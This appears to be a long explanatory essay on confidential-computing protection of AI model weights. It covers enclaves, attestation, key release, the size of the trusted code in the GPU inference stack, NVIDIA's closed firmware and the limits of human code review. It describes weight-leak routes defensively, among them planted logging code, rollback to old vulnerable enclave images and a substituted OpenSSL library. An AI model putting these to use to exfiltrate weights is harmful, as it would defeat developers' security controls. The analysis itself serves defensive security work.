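# The size of the trusted computing base in GPU inference and the limits of code review

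## What must be trusted when weights are decrypted inside an enclave

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model combines with each input to compute an answer. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model cheaply, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND (2024), the US policy research organization, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for running a model. RAND's report defines five security levels for weights. A system at the highest level, SL5, could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

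Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and on the network, but not during use, because the computation needs the actual numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are not yet ready for the scale and speed of AI inference. Developers therefore want a place where decrypted (plaintext) weights can exist while nobody can read them, including the staff who run the servers. Chip makers offer enclaves for this purpose. An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host computer, its operators and its operating system cannot read.

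An enclave's isolation blocks access from outside, but it doesn't protect against the software inside, which has to handle the weights to do its work. That software normally includes an operating system, GPU drivers, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, the machine-learning framework PyTorch and a server program that answers requests, and someone has to establish that all of it can be trusted.

### The path of one weight file

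A paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design for handling model weights after training. The model's developer encrypts the weights file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and decrypts only for callers that its policy allows. The encrypted file can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

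To serve the model, a program on the host starts an enclave. An enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its guest operating system, is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel and AMD processors have features that create CVMs. The guest operating system can be a full, general-purpose one. In one setup that NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes as validated, the guest runs Ubuntu Linux.

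As the CVM boots, the hardware computes a hash of the code being loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. It signs the hash with a key that chains back to the hardware itself. This signed statement, called the attestation, identifies the code the enclave loaded. In the reference design, the attestation also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated.

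The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If both checks pass, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's fresh public key and sends it back. The host carries all this traffic but cannot decrypt the data key, because the matching private key exists only in enclave memory. This conditional handover of the weight-decryption key is called key release.

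The enclave can now decrypt the file, which puts plaintext weights in the CVM's memory. The weights must then be copied to the GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. If the GPU has its own protected environment, software in the CVM typically encrypts the weights again for the transfer, and the GPU decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU then runs GPU kernels (small programs, unrelated to an operating system's kernel) that multiply the weights by the user's input, and the answer is sent back the same way.

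The weights pass through the CVM unencrypted, so whoever controls the CVM can get them even if the GPU works perfectly. If only the accelerator held the key, the host would route data it could not read. Commercial hardware does not yet support this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force working towards RAND's top security level, notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's enclave for both memory isolation and code verification. It cites Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024, as an example that does not require trusting the CPU.

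### What belongs to the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or malicious behavior could break a stated security property, which here is the secrecy of the weights. Calling a part "trusted" means that the weights may leak if it misbehaves, not that it is trustworthy.

The TCB is defined only relative to a stated security property. The host is in the TCB for availability because it can block the CVM from starting or cut its network connection, but it is outside the TCB for secrecy because it handles only ciphertext as long as the enclave hardware works correctly.

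For secrecy, the TCB includes the CPU and GPU with their firmware, the guest operating system, the driver (the software that controls the GPU), the CUDA libraries, PyTorch, and the inference server, a program such as vLLM that accepts requests, batches them and runs the model. The software alone has millions of lines of code. The TCB also includes components that never enter the enclave. A faulty KMS could release the key to the wrong caller, and a compromised compiler or build server could add code to the image that doesn't appear in its source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the build environment as an especially rewarding target for that reason.

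People often confuse the TCB with three other things. One is the attack surface, the part of a system that an attacker can reach with input of his own choosing. A proxy on the host that relays network traffic is fully exposed to attack but is outside the TCB for secrecy. A GPU driver function that no request ever triggers is inside the TCB but adds almost nothing to the attack surface. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd to the effect that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". That is good advice against outsiders who look for honest mistakes. It helps less against a flaw that someone planted on purpose and disguised as ordinary code or an honest mistake, because that person chose both its location and its trigger.

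Attestation does not measure all the code that must be trusted. The enclave's hashes do not include the compiler or the KMS, though the secrecy of the weights depends on both. If an image downloads a Python package after booting, the boot measurements do not cover the package unless the image itself records the addition.

People may have read only a small part of the trusted code, and a matching hash doesn't show that anyone has read any of it. Reviewers also read source code, while the processor runs a compiled binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest checking that the two match, either with a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and compare the results, or with tools that compare the binary with the source. Either method links the running program to its source code but gives no assurance about source code that nobody has reviewed.

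### A valid attestation for a program that leaks

Suppose an engineer adds a diagnostic routine to the inference server. When a calculation produces an invalid number, the routine logs the surrounding values, including slices of the weight matrices. The log goes out through the host to the developer's monitoring system, as server logs usually do. Through carelessness or design, a certain odd request triggers the routine every time.

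Attestation can succeed even if the approved image contains code that leaks the weights. The team builds the image and adds its hash to the approved list. When the confidential virtual machine boots, the hardware signs an accurate attestation, and the key management service matches the hash and releases the decryption key. If the code writes pieces of the weights to the logs in response to an unusual request, anyone who can send that request and read the logs can collect the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes less than twelve days.

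Attestation identifies the enclave's code by its hash but does not establish whether that code leaks the weights, so a leak can occur even when attestation works correctly. In the reference design, the hardware does not prevent the enclave program from sending decrypted weights out through its communication interface, so the program's developers must ensure that it doesn't.

Real leaks could be much harder to recognize than a log full of numbers. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight by its position, which looks harmless but lets a caller extract every weight by running it for every position. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which a compromised host leaks data by running individually approved operations in a particular sequence. They write that current implementations lack a mechanism to prevent this, so signing each operation does not rule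 out leaks either.

An image also still produces a correct attestation after the developer finds a flaw in it. If the developer fixes the logging flaw and ships a new image, an attacker who controls the host can start the old image and exploit the flaw unless someone removes the old image's hash from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the company's documentation for running encrypted models on a customer's premises, has a list of what its confidential computing does and does not protect against. It protects against a host administrator who reads guest memory, a thief who pulls unencrypted weights off a disk, the extraction of keys from a virtual machine's usual secret stores, and someone who attaches standard debugging tools. It does not protect against:

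- a malicious guest image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the CVM
- an application that logs payloads
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, meaning leaks through things like timing or memory access patterns
- physical attack

The first three items concern software that would pass attestation. NVIDIA had in mind a customer who runs another company's model, so the malicious image threatens the customer's data and the payloads are the customer's prompts. A developer that wants to keep weights away from its own staff faces the same gap, but its own engineers supply the image, and the logging routine to worry about is one that writes out weights.

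### Who approves the code

In the logging example, the decision that mattered was adding a hash to a list. The approvers are the small group whose sign-off makes an enclave image eligible to receive the weight key, and they differ between designs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which presents early research, describes a secure build server that signs programs only after several engineers have reviewed them, and a key server that makes the final decision on whether an environment is trusted. In NVIDIA's scheme, the model owner defines the approved measurements, and a separate key-release authority maintains the reference values and applies the policy. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to jointly authorize any operation on the weights, at least one from the most heavily vetted tier of staff.

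At its third security level and above, RAND asks for two approvals on any change to sensitive code. At the fourth, it also asks for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and adopting it, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

Anyone who can edit the KMS policy also counts as an approver, whatever their formal role, because they can write a rule that admits a different caller. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that such a person can technically decrypt the weights. Careful review of engineers' changes gives little protection if a cloud administrator can change the policy alone. RAND's benchmark for its fourth security level avoids this problem by having the enclave generate the key and never release it, but someone must still approve the code that runs alongside the key.

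The same benchmark requires that at SL4 the enclave "will only run prespecified and audited signed code". SL5 inherits every SL4 control, so the requirement applies there too. This code only has to turn encrypted weights and a user's request into an answer, and it must have no way to send out the weights, the key or anything else that the model did not directly produce. Machines can enforce two parts of the requirement. Attestation with key release ensures that the code is prespecified, and a signature check ensures that it is signed. The audit depends on people, and the requirement doesn't specify how thorough it must be.

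RAND based its benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed a good deal about what SL4 and SL5 need but agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. Later documents repeat the demand for audited code, but they are not independent confirmation because they come from a small community that largely shares one view. The chief executive of Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, co-wrote the RAND report, and the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from staff at both Irregular and Anthropic.

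### The argument against relying on approval

If approval rests on review, and the code is the ordinary inference stack, there is an obvious argument that the approval proves little:

1. Code that runs where the weights are in plaintext can leak them.
2. The approvers vouch for that code by reviewing it.
3. The stack is too large, too changeable and too closed to review.
4. So the approvers' sign-off does not show that the weights are safe.

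Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a flaw in any software running in the enclave, including the Linux kernel and PyTorch, endangers it. This is hard to deny when a confidential virtual machine holds everything. Confinement avoids the problem by letting code handle a secret while a smaller component controls everything that code can send out. Anthropic's loader uses a related idea, keeping most of the inference server away from decrypted data.

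NVIDIA in effect disputes the second step. According to its documentation, the parties to a deployment can do without unrestricted review of each other's source code and instead agree on signed artifacts, measured builds, allowed network paths and logging rules, though high-assurance deployments may still need source review or an outside audit. I think that exception matters more than the rule here, because NVIDIA itself lists vulnerable inference code among the problems the technology leaves open. Restricting network paths helps, but only if whatever enforces the restrictions sits outside the suspect code.

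The third step is a claim about quantities and could be false. RAND judged in 2024 that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because of their many dependencies, and that securing them or building an in-house replacement would take a very significant effort. For SL4, it advises shrinking the exposed part of the system until people can review what remains, often by hand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise advise keeping third-party content in the image to a minimum. The SL5 draft keeps fast-changing code, namely experiments that AI models write and run, outside the weight enclaves, where code may run without the full human review.

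The conclusion is about whether the evidence justifies an approval, and the weights may be safe even if it doesn't. Approvers can also catch problems without reading the whole stack. They would probably reject a crude version of the logging routine if it arrived as a forty-line change, but a version written by someone who expected review would be harder to catch.

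## What the inference stack contains and how large it is

How easily the ordinary inference stack can be reviewed depends on how much code it has, how fast that code changes and how much of the source is available, all of which vary by layer. The Linux kernel's source is public, but it has tens of millions of lines. The CUDA software that moves weights to the GPU is much smaller, but NVIDIA ships it only as compiled binaries.

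Layers also differ in privilege. Kernel-mode code can read and change all of the CVM's memory. User-mode code can reach only its own process's memory, unless it runs as root, the administrator account, which can inspect other processes. The enclave hardware does not isolate programs inside the CVM from one another.

### The layers inside the boundary

The guest operating system's kernel, normally Linux, allocates memory, schedules programs and passes data to and from the host. It runs in kernel mode, so a flaw in any running part of it can expose the weights, whichever program loaded them.

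The guest's user space is the rest of the operating system: the program that starts services, the C library, the shell, encryption libraries and the agent that fetches attestations. Most of this software does not need access to the weights, but a service that runs as root can read the inference server's memory, and a shared library runs inside every program that loads it. For example, NVIDIA's CUDA software calls the encryption library OpenSSL to encrypt data on the way to the GPU, so OpenSSL receives that data in plaintext.

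According to NVIDIA's driver notes, the driver adds up to five modules to the Linux kernel. The main module controls the GPU and negotiates the secret from which the CVM and the GPU derive the keys for their encrypted link, so it could decrypt all traffic on that link. The unified virtual memory (UVM) module gives programs a single address space covering both CPU and GPU memory, and moves data between the two. The remaining modules handle displays, graphics and direct access to GPU memory by other devices. All of them run in kernel mode.

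The other half of the driver, the CUDA user-mode driver, runs inside the inference process. It allocates GPU memory, prepares transfers and launches GPU kernels. The CUDA runtime is a more convenient interface on top of it. Neither needs special privilege to get the weights, because the server passes them in to be copied. The user-mode driver also obtains link keys from the kernel-mode driver, so this closed-source component has both the plaintext and the keys that protect it in transit.

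cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations, supply many of the GPU kernels. Part of each library runs on the CPU inside the inference process, and the GPU kernels read plaintext weights in GPU memory. Other vendors' libraries can come along too. Arch Linux's *python-pytorch-cuda 2.8.0-4* (2025), a package page from a Linux distribution, includes Intel's MKL mathematics library, which is also closed, among PyTorch's dependencies.

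PyTorch keeps the weights in arrays called tensors and passes each step of the model's computation to a suitable library. Its core is in C++ and its programming interface is in Python. Python adds an interpreter and many packages for jobs such as splitting text into tokens, handling web requests and writing logs. Packages in the same Python process have no protection from each other, so a logging package can find the model's tensors in memory or replace one of PyTorch's functions with its own.

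The inference server is the top layer of the stack and calls PyTorch to run the model. It usually needs only ordinary user privilege, but it handles untrusted input, holds the weights and sends out answers, so a leak can happen through the server alone.

### How large each layer is

The best count is for Linux. On 30 June 2026 the blogger sk ran four counting tools on the first test release of Linux 7.2 and reported the results in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. Counting every line in every file gave 43.2 million. Two tools that recognize programming languages, tokei and scc, gave 42.6 million lines, made up of about 32.4 million of code, 4.9 million of comments and 5.3 million blank.

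The line count depends on the tool. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes the 43-million figure to cloc, another widely used tool. When sk ran cloc with default settings, it counted 40.4 million lines. The total was lower mostly because cloc skipped about 2.1 million lines of Device Tree files, which describe the hardware on particular circuit boards.

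Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports that the first test release of Linux 6.14 had 40.1 million lines, twice as many as the kernel had in 2015. By mid-2026 the kernel had grown to 43.2 million lines, an increase of 3.1 million in about 17 months, or about 2.2 million lines a year.

*Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) analyzes PyTorch's history with Git-of-Theseus, a tool that tracks how long each added line survives. A version of the paper with data from January 2024 reports that PyTorch gained 0.4 million lines a year on average and that most added code stayed unchanged. The average includes a large jump in 2018, when PyTorch absorbed another framework, Caffe2. Extrapolating this rate from PyTorch's public release around the start of 2017 gives between 3 and 4 million lines now, but a current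 count could differ a good deal.

Closed software can only be weighed in bytes. The figures below are installed sizes from Linux distributions' package pages:

- The CUDA toolkit, which contains cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime, takes up 4.7 GB according to Arch Linux's *cuda 13.2.1-3* (2026). This includes tools for developers, such as a debugger.
- The toolkit was the same size in Arch Linux's *cuda 13.0.2-1* (2025), but Artix Linux's *cuda 12.9.1-2* (2025) has 7.0 GB for the last version before CUDA 13, so it shrank by a third.
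- The CUDA user-mode driver is 28 MB in both of the versions on Debian's *libcuda1* pages, from the 550 and 535 driver series.
- PyTorch with CUDA support is 1.2 GiB in Arch Linux's *python-pytorch-cuda* (2026), about the same as seven months earlier.

The largest set of closed firmware files is for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small on-chip processor that manages the GPU. The Debian NVIDIA Maintainers' package of these files takes up 103 MB for driver 580.142, while Debian's *firmware-nvidia-gsp* package takes up 61 MB for the older driver 550.163.01.

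| Layer | Latest size | Growth | Source public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 42.6 million lines, 32.4 million of them code (June 2026) | about 2.2 million lines a year | yes |
| Guest user space | no total | no figure | mostly |
| NVIDIA kernel-mode and UVM drivers | no total | new source with every driver release | yes, in the open version |
| GSP firmware | 103 MB (driver 580.142) | up 70% from driver 550.163.01 | no |
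| FSP and SEC2 firmware | no figure | no figure | no |
| CUDA user-mode driver | 28 MB (driver 550.163.01) | flat since driver 535.247.01 | no |
| CUDA toolkit, with runtime and cuBLAS | 4.7 GB (May 2026) | flat since October 2025, after a drop from 7.0 GB | mostly not |
| cuDNN | no figure | no figure | no |
| PyTorch | 1.2 GiB compiled (April 2026); perhaps 3 to 4 million lines | about 0.4 million lines a year, up to January 2024 | yes |
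| Python and its packages | no total | no figure | mostly |
| Inference server, such as vLLM | no total for the source | no figure | yes |

The empty cells matter because some of these layers are large. The guest's user space and the Python packages vary from one image to the next, so no single number would fit every deployment. For vLLM, the useful measurement is the total size of its dependencies, which belongs in the discussion of methods for removing unused code.

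### Why lines of code are a crude measure

Much of the Linux source never runs in an inference server. The AMD graphics driver has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk, many of them machine-generated register definitions. A guest with an NVIDIA GPU does not need any of it. With the Device Tree files and about 0.8 million lines of documentation, the irrelevant text comes to over 9 million lines. Most drivers for other hardware are irrelevant too.

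Linux keeps many drivers in separate modules and loads them only when it finds matching hardware. Unloaded modules are usually harmless, but in a CVM the untrusted host supplies the virtual hardware. The host may be able to present an unexpected device and so make the guest load a driver that the approvers never considered. Leaving unneeded drivers out of the image prevents this and means the approvers don't have to read them.

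Source repositories also contain test code, build scripts and support for other processors. These may not end up in the image, although a malicious build script can change what does. A line count also doesn't distinguish generated constants from code that decrypts model weights. A short function with an odd memory calculation can take longer to check than a whole file of register names.

Megabytes are an even worse measure of code size, because a compiled library may contain data tables and versions of the same GPU kernel for several generations of GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the driver installs separate firmware files for different GPU architectures, so any one GPU loads only part of the 103 MB GSP package. Some of the package's 70% growth could come from support for new architectures, and we can't tell from package sizes how much came from that and how much from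 new functions.

The user-mode driver hardly changed in size between two driver series, but NVIDIA could still have rewritten much of it. Outsiders can see that two binaries differ but not which lines of source changed.

### What NVIDIA has opened and what it has kept closed

NVIDIA began publishing the source of its Linux kernel modules with driver release R515, under licenses that let anyone modify and redistribute it, according to NVIDIA's announcement. An AI developer can therefore read the NVIDIA code that runs in kernel mode and build the modules itself. NVIDIA still ships a proprietary version of the modules but recommends the open one on every GPU that supports it.

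This openness is limited because the GSP now does work that the driver used to do on the CPU, including starting and managing the GPU. According to a reverse-engineering post on threedots.ovh, the GSP firmware in one of the first R515 drivers was already a single 39 MB binary, without the symbol names that would help a reader work out what each part does. The open modules show the requests they send to the GSP but not how the GSP carries them out.

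According to NVIDIA, the open modules must run with the closed GSP firmware and user-mode components from the same driver release. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* attributes the need to ship separate firmware versions to an unstable interface between the firmware and the driver. So a developer who wants a security fix in the open modules has to accept new closed binaries too.

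How the closed parts protect data was largely undocumented until a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University studied them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper for the 2026 MLSys conference, examined NVIDIA's H100, the company's first GPU generation with confidential computing. Three processors on the GPU do most of the security work, and NVIDIA publishes source for none of their firmware:

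- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signatures on the firmware for the GSP.
- The GSP manages the GPU and agrees on a shared secret with the kernel-mode driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) appears to set up the protected region of GPU memory and produce the GPU's attestation report. It also verifies signed commands and wipes memory.

At startup, the kernel-mode driver loads the GSP's firmware from its own files into ordinary memory and sends the FSP the firmware's location, hash and signature. The FSP copies and checks a small first program, which then checks and starts the main GSP firmware. The GSP and the driver then agree on a master secret, from which both derive 44 keys: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move large blocks of data in and out of the GPU.

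Software in the CVM can then check the GPU's attestation report. The report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, which the software compares with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. A match establishes that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA approved. The approvers can tie a hash of the open kernel modules to source they have read, but for the firmware they can only decide whether to trust NVIDIA's approval.

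### How researchers reconstructed the closed parts

Gu and colleagues had no source for the firmware and no detailed public specification, so they observed the closed parts from outside. They added logging to the open kernel-mode and UVM drivers to see which GPU processor each request went to. For the closed CUDA software, they wrote a test program that allocated memory, copied data and launched GPU kernels. They then loaded a modified version of OpenSSL to record every encryption call the CUDA driver made.

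The researchers substituted an altered OpenSSL to learn about the closed CUDA driver, but an attacker could use the same substitution. Anyone who got an altered OpenSSL into the approved image would see the data the driver encrypts in plaintext. Reviewing the inference server and PyTorch would therefore not be enough, even if the driver were perfect.

To interpret their observations, the team compared them with NVIDIA's patents, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, talks and forum posts, which did not always agree. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles GPU attestation, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. The researchers argue that the difference has no effect on security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair as a claim about security, but a reviewer who wanted to check the attestation code would not know which processor's firmware contains it.

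The researchers also tested the firewall that limits what the host can read through the GPU's control registers, the memory locations that hold its settings and status. A scanning program read all 4.2 million positions in the register space. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA does not publicly document what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones are harmless and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

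### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

On the H100, the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory directly, so data has to pass through a staging buffer, a memory area that the host can also read and change. The software must therefore encrypt or sign anything sensitive before putting it there. The researchers found six kinds of traffic that use such buffers, each with its own code. NVIDIA had added protection to older software one path at a time, with uneven results.

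The contents of commands that the kernel-mode driver sends to the GSP are encrypted, but the surrounding bookkeeping is in plaintext. A host can easily find the bookkeeping by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address, because the table of the buffer's addresses starts that way. The bookkeeping includes the positions of the next commands to read and write. By changing these positions, an attacker might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, but couldn't read or alter their contents.

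Someone timing small memory transfers between the driver and the GSP could estimate their size, because transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The researchers recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one CVM. The only leak they saw from GPU memory faults was a counter that advances when a fault occurs, and they rated the risk as low because faults are rare.

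The UVM driver starts its secure channels with signed commands to SEC2, but the pointers to those commands and the signals that report their completion are unprotected. An attacker could point SEC2 at different commands, though SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature. Later UVM commands, which contain sensitive details such as memory addresses, are encrypted.

The process for wiping GPU memory has a similar gap. SEC2 checks the signature on each wipe command, but the host can read the commands and forge the completion signal. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot protect its replies. The researchers found no explanation for this design. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as wiped before it is, though the researchers did not demonstrate a leak of leftover data this way.

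The sixth path, CUDA traffic, carries the model weights. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call OpenSSL. But the closed driver and runtime arrange the transfers without exposing them to the open kernel modules, so the researchers marked both the secrecy and the integrity of this path as unknown. They suggest that the CPU side encrypts the weights and a copy engine decrypts them inside protected GPU memory, but they call this account reasoned speculation.

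Their conference slides conclude that NVIDIA's technology "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The claim about bulk data is probably right for weights, since the driver has the necessary keys and uses encryption. But that is inferred, whereas the gaps in the other paths were observed directly. None of those gaps exposed plaintext weights. Someone would notice a terabyte of unencrypted data in the staging buffer, so the bigger worry about the CUDA path is that a subtle mistake or planted flaw could weaken the encryption while the traffic still looked random.

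The tests also covered only a single H100 per CVM, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. Large models need many GPUs, and the H100's multi-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic between them, for performance reasons. On newer hardware, a feature called Trusted I/O should let a GPU read the CVM's private memory directly, so the software would no longer have to encrypt each transfer and copy it through a staging buffer. As of driver series 590, however, both the H100 generation and its successor, Blackwell, still used staging buffers.

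### Totals

Linux and PyTorch, the two layers with usable line counts for public source code, total about 46 million lines, more than nine-tenths of them in Linux. This total includes comments and blank lines, along with drivers that no inference server needs, so it overstates how much of that code a reviewer would have to read. But it omits NVIDIA's open modules, the guest's user space, Python, its packages and the inference server, some of which handle the weights more directly than most of Linux does.

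About 4.8 GB of the stack exists mainly as binaries, and nearly all of that is the CUDA toolkit. Excluding the developer tools would reduce this figure, while including cuDNN and the FSP and SEC2 firmware would increase it. The closed user-mode driver is 28 MB, less than 1% of the total, but it handles every weight on its way to the GPU.

The public code with known growth rates gains about 2.6 million lines a year, 2.2 million in Linux and 0.4 million in PyTorch. These net figures understate how much code changes, because they leave out edited lines and subtract deletions from additions. Linux 7.1, for instance, removed more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code, but the source tree as a whole kept growing. More than 2,000 developers contributed to that release, over 300 of them for the first time.

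A developer can avoid some of these changes by staying on an older kernel and accepting only security fixes, which greatly reduces the new code to check. This is harder with NVIDIA's software, because a driver update replaces the open modules, the GSP firmware and the user-mode driver together. PyTorch also changes quickly, and went from version 2.8 to 2.11 between September 2025 and April 2026. The approvers have to sign off again on each update that enters the image, and for the closed parts they have no source changes to read.

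## How much code a small group can read, and what reading misses

The approvers could in principle read the 46 million public lines of Linux and PyTorch, or whichever part of them ends up in the enclave image. Whether they can in practice depends on how fast a person can read code and still notice what is wrong with it. Software engineers have measured this since the 1970s, and they recommend reading slowly.

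### Kinds of review

Most code review in software companies is change review, in which a colleague reads the lines that differ from the previous version and approves them or asks for corrections before the new code joins the project. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites figures from Google, where the median change waited less than four hours for approval and the median developer did four reviews a week. A change reviewer can establish that an edit does roughly what its author claims, but takes the surrounding code as given. A team that starts reviewing every change therefore learns nothing about flaws already in the code.

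An inspection covers a whole component, including old code. Michael Fagan described a formal version at IBM in 1976, with separate stages for planning, an overview, individual preparation, a joint inspection, rework and follow-up. It took a lot of effort, up to 3% of a project's total according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Inspectors can find flaws of any age, but their findings apply only to the version they read.

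In an outside audit, paid specialists examine a system for a fixed time and within an agreed scope, so knowing that a system was audited means little without knowing what the auditors could see and for how long. Government Technology reported that Voatz, which makes a smartphone voting app, had been through five audits by people who could not see its source code. One of them, in 2018, found only low-severity configuration issues. In early 2020 the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of effort on the app with access to the source code. It made 79 findings and rated a third of them high severity, according to Biometric Update's *Third-party Voatz security assessment says third of findings were ‘high severity’*.

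In an adversarial test, people attack the running system. Washington, D.C. invited the public to do this to an internet voting pilot in 2010, and within 48 hours one team had nearly complete control of the server. Election officials didn't notice for almost two business days. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system has none, especially none planted by someone who alone knows how to trigger it.

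RAND's demand for "audited" code could refer to any of these. Only inspection involves reading all the code, so measurements of inspection speed matter most for the approvers.

### How fast people read and how much they find

The usual guideline is 200 lines an hour, which 2008 slides from NDIA, a US defense-industry association, already treat as a classic. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which applies software engineering practices to spreadsheets, collects several early studies of how many errors inspectors found at different speeds. In Basili and Perricone's data, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 and 0.6% at 200. Russell, in 1991, measured 3.7% at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750.

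At 150 lines an hour, Russell's inspectors found three times as many errors per line as Basili and Perricone's, so the absolute numbers don't transfer from one project to another. In both sets of data, though, the number of errors found per line falls steeply as reading speed rises. Multiplying each of Russell's rates by its reading speed gives about six errors an hour, whether the inspectors read slowly or fast. A manager who judged reviewers by errors found per hour would therefore see no harm in fast reading, although at 750 lines an hour the inspectors missed nearly four-fifths of the errors that slow readers would have found.

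These comparisons may be misleading if inspectors read faster when the code is simple and has few errors to find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to address this by controlling for developer ability and other factors. They used two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and record every defect. Review speed still mattered, and developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in their code.

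*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from the same kind of course, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects introduced during design. The reviewers were checking small programs they had written themselves. They knew what the code was for, which approvers reading PyTorch often won't, but they also had the author's blind spots.

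The best-known industrial measurement comes from the software company SmartBear, which studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco in the mid-2000s. The account on CMCrossroads recommends reading 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour. Conley, a software developer, quotes a related finding that reviewers going faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear sells a tool for reviewing small changes, so it had an interest in the result, but its numbers are consistent with the older ones.

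In practice, inspectors often read faster than the guideline. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) describes a software project in which they read about 630 lines an hour, after 550 and 685 in two earlier rounds. Their true reading speed was lower, because the count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed them to particular parts of the code. Repeated inspection finds more errors, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), another work on spreadsheets that draws on software data, estimates that even several rounds find only about 90% of them.

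Most of this evidence is more than fifteen years old, and the earliest inspectors worked on programs quite unlike a modern inference server. Recent research has mostly studied change review, because few companies still hold formal inspections. It supports the older findings and in one respect is more discouraging. *The End of Code Review* cites Czerwonka and colleagues' conclusion that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic, and that their main value lies in spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The paper argues for handing inspection to AI agents, and such results favor its case. But *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey that does not argue for this, reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security.

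Reviewers may ignore security because nobody asked them to look for it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested this by having developers review a change that contained a common, easily recognized vulnerability. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the study was about security and invited them to look again. Many had missed the vulnerability at first, and a significant share found it once they knew it was there, according to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022).

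In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed a change with two vulnerabilities. Of those who got no security instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of the 117 whom the researchers told to focus on security, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second. Several participants who missed a flaw thought it wasn't their job to find it, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

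When a rule requires two approvals, and the two reviewers work independently with a 3% chance each of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 6%. With security instructions, that chance rises to 71% for the harder flaw and 86% for the easier one. Real pairs of reviewers probably do worse, because each knows that the other will look.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

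The cost of one complete reading follows from a simple formula:

reviewer-years = lines of code ÷ (lines per hour × hours per year)

Suppose the approvers remove most of Linux's drivers and are left with 10 million lines, a round number for illustration. A reviewer who does nothing else might read for 1,500 hours a year. At 200 lines an hour, he covers 300,000 lines a year, so one pass over the code takes about 33 reviewer-years.

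The table repeats the calculation for the speeds in the studies above. The last column applies it to the 0.4 million lines that PyTorch gained in an average year up to January 2024.

| Lines per hour | Where the speed comes from | 10 million lines, one reader | 10 million lines, two readers | One year of PyTorch growth, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | slowest speed in Basili and Perricone | 133 reviewer-years | 267 | 10.7 |
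| 150 | slowest speed in Russell | 44 | 89 | 3.6 |
| 200 | common guideline | 33 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 450 | middle speed in Russell | 15 | 30 | 1.2 |
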